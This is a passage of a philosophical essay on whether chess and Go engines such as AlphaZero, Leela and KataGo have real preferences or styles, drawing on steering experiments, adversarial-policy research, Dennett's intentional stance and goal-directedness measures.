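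Sandmann and colleagues tested steering only on puzzles, where the best move is unusually likely to be a sacrifice. Full games between the steered network and the original could test whether the caution helps it win. If the caution is a useful habit, the steered network should lose more points in ordinary positions than it gains in tactical ones. If the steered network won more often, the caution would be harder to explain as a means to winning.

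AlphaZero's designers describe forgotten puzzles as failures of the network, not of its training objective. By their standard, the caution is a malfunction, though it could still be called a habit. On Butlin's account of functions, training would have kept the caution because it helped to win games, so its function is to help win, even where it fails to.

The caution is a failure by the standard of the designers' aim, but that does not make the caution theirs. Similarly, when a drinks machine accepts worthless discs, neither the owner nor the machine wants it to. A defender of the derived-goal view can therefore say that the aim of winning belongs to the designers and that the lost games are errors in carrying it out. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that everything a program acquires in pursuit of an aim belongs to whoever set the aim.

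The evidence best supports the view that the network learned a habit because the habit usually leads to wins. The habit belongs to the network in the limited sense that it explains the network's choices and nobody else wanted those choices. It does not give the network a goal that competes with winning.

### The network and the whole engine

The designers never meant the move prior to have the final word, since the search can overrule it. In the example, suppose that the search has tried the rook capture and the king move once each. On the scale from −1 to +1, the value estimates after these moves are about 0.99 and −0.90. With the final priors from the table and Leela's default starting value for c, about 1.75, the search formula gives

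Rook capture: 0.99 + 1.75 × 0.32 × √2 / 2 ≈ 1.39

King move: −0.90 + 1.75 × 0.53 × √2 / 2 ≈ −0.24

This leaves out an adjustment Leela makes to its priors, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The search now favours the rook capture despite its lower prior.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions it could search, and also tried a version that took its priors from layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each version played the correct first move.

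| Positions searched | Priors from the final layer | Priors from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The complete engine almost always finds the right move if it searches long enough, so it would be misleading to say that Leela as a whole prefers quiet moves to winning ones. The caution delays the right move and sometimes prevents it when time is short. Similarly, a person may recoil from a queen sacrifice at first but play it after a minute's thought. Most people would judge that person's preferences by the move chosen after thinking, though the first reaction is also a fact about the person.

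AlphaZero may not share Leela's caution. The two use the same training method, but AlphaZero's network is convolutional, while this Leela network is a transformer, in which every square can exchange information with every other. AlphaZero is also famous for sacrificing material, though that reputation comes from games it played with search. Kramnik thought that further training made AlphaZero more selective about sacrifices, which could have made its move prior similarly cautious. Nobody outside DeepMind can check, because the company has not released the network.

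### KataGo's false evaluations

Programs trained by self-play can also lose because they misjudge a position, without favouring a particular kind of move. The best-known case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that builds on AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

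The opponent's main method is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and the capture decides the game. Giving KataGo much more search made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the usual convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

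When KataGo neglects the ring, it plays moves that would be reasonable if the ring were safe. Its mistake is therefore a false belief about the position, if it has beliefs at all, rather than a preference for something other than winning. Leela also misjudges the original position in its forgotten puzzles, but that error accompanies a measurable tendency towards one kind of move, and its evaluation usually becomes correct after the winning move. KataGo's evaluation can stay wrong for many moves, so its search keeps relying on the same mistake.

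## Whether the preferences are only projected by observers

"Caution" in Leela and "false belief" in KataGo are terms people normally use about other people. Perhaps all talk of AlphaZero's style borrows from how we describe people in the same way. The program multiplies numbers and outputs a move, and grandmasters describe its games as they would a colleague's. On this view, the style is only a human description, and AlphaZero has no preferences that could belong to anyone.

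People sometimes see purposes where there are none. Saying that an office printer jams out of spite, for example, does not help anyone predict the next jam. The question is whether attributing preferences to AlphaZero helps predict its moves.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three stances an opponent could take to predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent taking the physical stance traces the electricity through the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle but take far too long, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine is flooded. Someone taking the design stance follows the steps of the program and assumes that every part does its job. Someone taking the intentional stance ignores the workings, assumes the machine has certain goals and information, and works out the most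 rational move.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict them from the design stance. To predict AlphaZero's move that way, a person would have to work through 800 simulations with a network of millions of parameters. A copy of the program could do that, but an opponent without one does best to assume that AlphaZero is trying to win.

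Dennett thought that worries about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced. The predictions are the same whether one speaks of its desires or its goal specifications. He added that a player can always refuse to adopt the intentional stance toward the computer, but must then accept losing to it.

Assuming that AlphaZero plays to win does not describe its style. Dennett estimated in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, that leaves about three. A description of AlphaZero's style is informative if it helps predict which of those three AlphaZero will play.

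### The program that got its queen out early

In his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, Dennett recalled a programmer saying of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early", and the tendency emerged from its parts working together.

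Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, suggested two ways this could happen. A program might consider moves by its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, the other pieces' moves will keep scoring too low and the queen will come out early. Or the program might fight for the centre so clumsily that good opponents can force it to protect its knights with the queen. Cummins thinks it is misleading in this second case to say that the program believes anything about its queen, because the queen comes out partly as a result of how its opponents play.

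AlphaZero's style fits the example well. Nothing in its code refers to sacrifices, but players can describe its sacrifices and expect it to make more. Opponents such as Stockfish may also contribute to what observers see.

AlphaZero, by contrast, learned its tendencies. The early queen moves were an unintended flaw, but AlphaZero kept making sacrifices through millions of training games in which unsound ones lowered its score. Dennett described regularities of this kind in his 1991 paper, saying that "self-designing systems" settle into them because they are good design. He wrote that such a system need not represent its rules explicitly, any more than a bird's wing represents the principles of aerodynamics.

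### As-if talk and real patterns

Searle and Dennett disagree about whether AlphaZero has preferences, though both can sound as if they deny that it does. On Searle's view, "AlphaZero likes open lines" only describes the system as if it had preferences, however well the description predicts its play, while Dennett holds that a description that predicts well has picked out something real.

A textbook page called *The Intentional Stance* blurs this difference. It groups Dennett with the eliminativists, who regard beliefs and desires as part of an outdated theory, and concludes that we lose nothing by denying that machines or people have real intentionality. Dennett's early work gives some support to this reading. Stich (2011) points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that Dennett promised to legitimise everyday mental notions and, barely a page later, called himself an eliminative materialist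 about them. By 1991, however, he was defending what he called mild realism.

Dennett explained this position with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, a much shorter message can describe each of the ten rows as ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

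One can apply this standard to the Ruy Lopez, where Black has thirty legal moves. If all are equally likely, naming one takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. In one of McGrath and colleagues' training runs, the Berlin defence had a prior of 92.8 per cent. If the network chose moves in proportion to its priors, an observer who knew them could use a code that takes 0.11 bits to name the Berlin. The reply 3...a6, with a prior of 2 per cent, would take 5.6 bits but would seldom occur. The preference for the Berlin is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's standard, even if the two replies are equally good.

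Dennett also put his point in terms of betting. People who bet on a real pattern make money if they allow for some errors, but he observed that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

Two people may also find different patterns in the same behaviour and both make money betting on their predictions, even if they disagree about some of them. Dennett accepted that there may then be no deeper fact about who is right. One observer might say that AlphaZero likes to attack the king, and another that it likes to restrict the opponent's pieces. If both descriptions predict equally well, observers can choose between them for convenience, but they haven't invented the regularities that make the predictions succeed.

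### Stich's objection and the granularity problem

Stich objects to Dennett's reliance on idealised rationality. Dennett predicts what a system will do by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have and acts on them rationally. This is a problem for describing a style, because a perfectly rational player would have no reason to prefer the Berlin to an equally good reply, so a method that predicts only rational moves would miss the preference.

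Dennett's 1971 paper contains a partial reply. An opponent starts by assuming that the computer is highly rational, and lowers that estimate wherever its play reveals flaws. This works for KataGo's failure to notice surrounded rings, but not for the Berlin, which is not a flaw. To predict the Berlin, an observer has to watch the network play and attribute an extra preference to it. Dennett's later paper allows for this, since it includes personal quirks, such as a player's belief about when to bring out the queen, among the patterns an observer can find.

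Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a broader case for projection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because observers can always describe a goal more or less specifically. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any piece or an end to its hunger. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

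The experiment is weak evidence about AlphaZero. Networks can store the same skill in many different arrangements of weights, so a classifier may fail on the weights even if the networks' activity differs in a consistent way. McGrath and colleagues' probes used AlphaZero's activity. The granularity problem is more serious, but observers can often narrow a description by offering the right choice. For example, they could test whether AlphaZero prefers quick wins by giving it positions with both a quick win and a slow one.

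List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more general reply. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it does not give them the ability. If a description of AlphaZero's style keeps predicting its moves, that is evidence of a stable tendency in the program, and researchers can also look for that tendency in other ways.

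### Betting on the next move

If observers were only projecting a style onto AlphaZero, grandmasters' descriptions of that style would fit the games they had already studied but would not help predict its moves in new ones. To be evidence of a real style, a description would have to predict those moves better than "it plays the strongest move", which already predicts a great deal.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to compare descriptions. They considered a triangle moving around a grid, and asked whether its path looked more like that of an agent heading for a goal or that of a device reacting to whatever was in front of it. Starting from even odds, they calculated

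P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

When the triangle went straight to a magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

The result depends on what the observer knows and how long each description is. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes AlphaGo's moves. A mechanical description of the network requires a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the description that it wants to win at Go is very simple.

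The same calculation can compare two descriptions of AlphaZero. Suppose an observer collects 20 new positions, each with two equally strong moves, one of which gives up a pawn for mobility. "It plays the strongest move" gives each move a probability of 0.5. Suppose the style description gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.8. If AlphaZero sacrifices in 16 of the positions, the odds in favour of the style description are

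(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47 to 1

If it sacrifices in only 10, the odds are about 87 to 1 against the style description. No one seems to have run this test on AlphaZero's sacrifices. Carlsen's guess about AlphaZero's plan was this kind of prediction, but it covered only one position.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues did something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. In one version, two paths were equally short, and one contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to keys might do so in about half. In another version, also without a door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps led towards the key. Describing the model as drawn to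 keys therefore adds information beyond saying that it takes the shortest path. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal states, because behaviour alone may not show whether a model lacks a goal or lacks the ability to reach it.

### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming a particular goal with how well one can predict them by guessing at random. For a single choice, the formula is

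MEG = E[log P(action | goal)] − log(1 / number of actions)

E is the average over what the system actually does. P comes from a model that pursues the goal at whatever level of competence best fits the system's behaviour, and is otherwise as random as possible.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model does the same, and with natural logarithms

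MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

For the Berlin, the answer depends on which goal the observer tests. In the run that strongly favoured the Berlin, the network would play it 98 per cent of the time if it chose only between the two main replies, in proportion to its priors. If the goal is a good result and the replies are equally good, the predicted split is even, so MEG is 0. If the goal is to play the Berlin, MEG is about 0.59.

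That higher score does not establish that the network has the Berlin as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system with fully predictable actions gets the top score if one treats those actions as its goal. The score of 0.59 does confirm a strong regularity, and the score of 0 shows that the aim of winning does not explain it.

One of their experiments also shows how observers can mistake a broad goal for a narrow one. They rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any of several squares. Its best strategy was to head for the nearest ones, so it seemed to want those in particular. AlphaZero may seem to want attacking wins for the same reason, because an attack is often the most reliable way to win. Its slower play under the ten-move castling ban supports this explanation. The attacks are real, but a taste for attack for its own sake therefore looks like a projection.

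*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests also checking whether a preference combines flexibly with other goals and with new knowledge, as a person's goals do when they want to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. AlphaZero's aim of winning combines with new rules to some extent, since its search can apply them at once. Its liking for mobility is harder to test this way, because AlphaZero cannot take on a second goal without retraining.

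### Blind judges and altered networks

Experts who know they are looking at AlphaZero's games may find what they expect from its reputation. Even Kramnik, who had not yet seen the measurements, knew whose games he was studying. A stricter test would mix AlphaZero's games with those of equally strong engines, remove the names and ask grandmasters to sort them by player.

If the grandmasters failed to recognise AlphaZero, much of its perceived style might come from its reputation. Success would be harder to interpret, because they might recognise AlphaZero by its openings, or by a familiar opponent's mistakes, and still be wrong about its preference for mobility. The test would therefore need varied opponents and positions from after the opening.

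Changing the network tests a description of it more directly. If a network is cautious, weakening the part of its activity that corresponds to caution should make it play more boldly. Steering Leela's network in this way had that effect. Dennett holds that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which one can test by varying it and seeing what changes. The steering experiment is the best evidence from any engine of AlphaZero's kind that the preferences are not only projected by observers, although it tested Leela's network without search.

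### Thin and thick descriptions

Dennett imagined predicting the behaviour of creatures on another planet from the intentional stance. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it assumes only that they perceive, reason and act, not that they share human hopes, pleasures or foibles. Descriptions of AlphaZero can be innocent in the same way. "It gives up pawns for mobility" is a thin description, which mentions only positions and choices, so anyone can count the cases. "It is brave" is a thick one because it also implies something about the player's experience or character, namely that it sees a danger and goes ahead despite it.

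AlphaZero chooses sacrifices when its search rates them highly, not in spite of a danger, so they do not meet that condition for bravery. Calling it "brave" may still help people predict its next move, since the word suggests a sacrifice is coming, but "it often sacrifices" would support the same prediction without implying danger or courage.

| Description | What it implies | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
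| Prefers the Berlin to 3...a6 | A lopsided choice between two good replies | Yes, for particular training runs |
| Gives up pawns for mobility | More such sacrifices than playing strength explains | Probably, but it needs a count against other engines |
| Likes attacking the king | Attacks even when another plan is as good | As a common means to winning, not yet as a taste |
| Romantic | Chess like that of the nineteenth-century attacking players, or a love of daring | Only as a comparison between games |
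| Brave | Awareness of danger and a willingness to face it | No |

### Whether projection helps the derived-goal view

If AlphaZero has no preferences, they don't belong to its designers by default, because there is no preference for mobility for anyone to own. The designers would still have their own wish for the program to win, which nobody disputes.

A defender of the derived-goal view could instead accept that the patterns are real and say that they belong to the designers. The defender could then no longer argue that observers only project the preferences, and would again have to explain how opposite preferences from different training runs could belong to the same engineers.

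Projection fits the derived-goal view better when a person wrote the preference into the program. Cummins considers a program explicitly instructed to bring the queen out early. He denies that the program believes it should do so, because it follows the rule but cannot reason from it or test it against evidence. The programmer, he says, "certainly believed it". An observer who attributes the belief to the program should therefore attribute it to the programmer instead. DeepMind's engineers, however, did not need any opinion about the Ruy Lopez for one of their networks to favour the Berlin. If it is a mistake to attribute that preference to the network, it does not follow that the preference belongs to the engineers.
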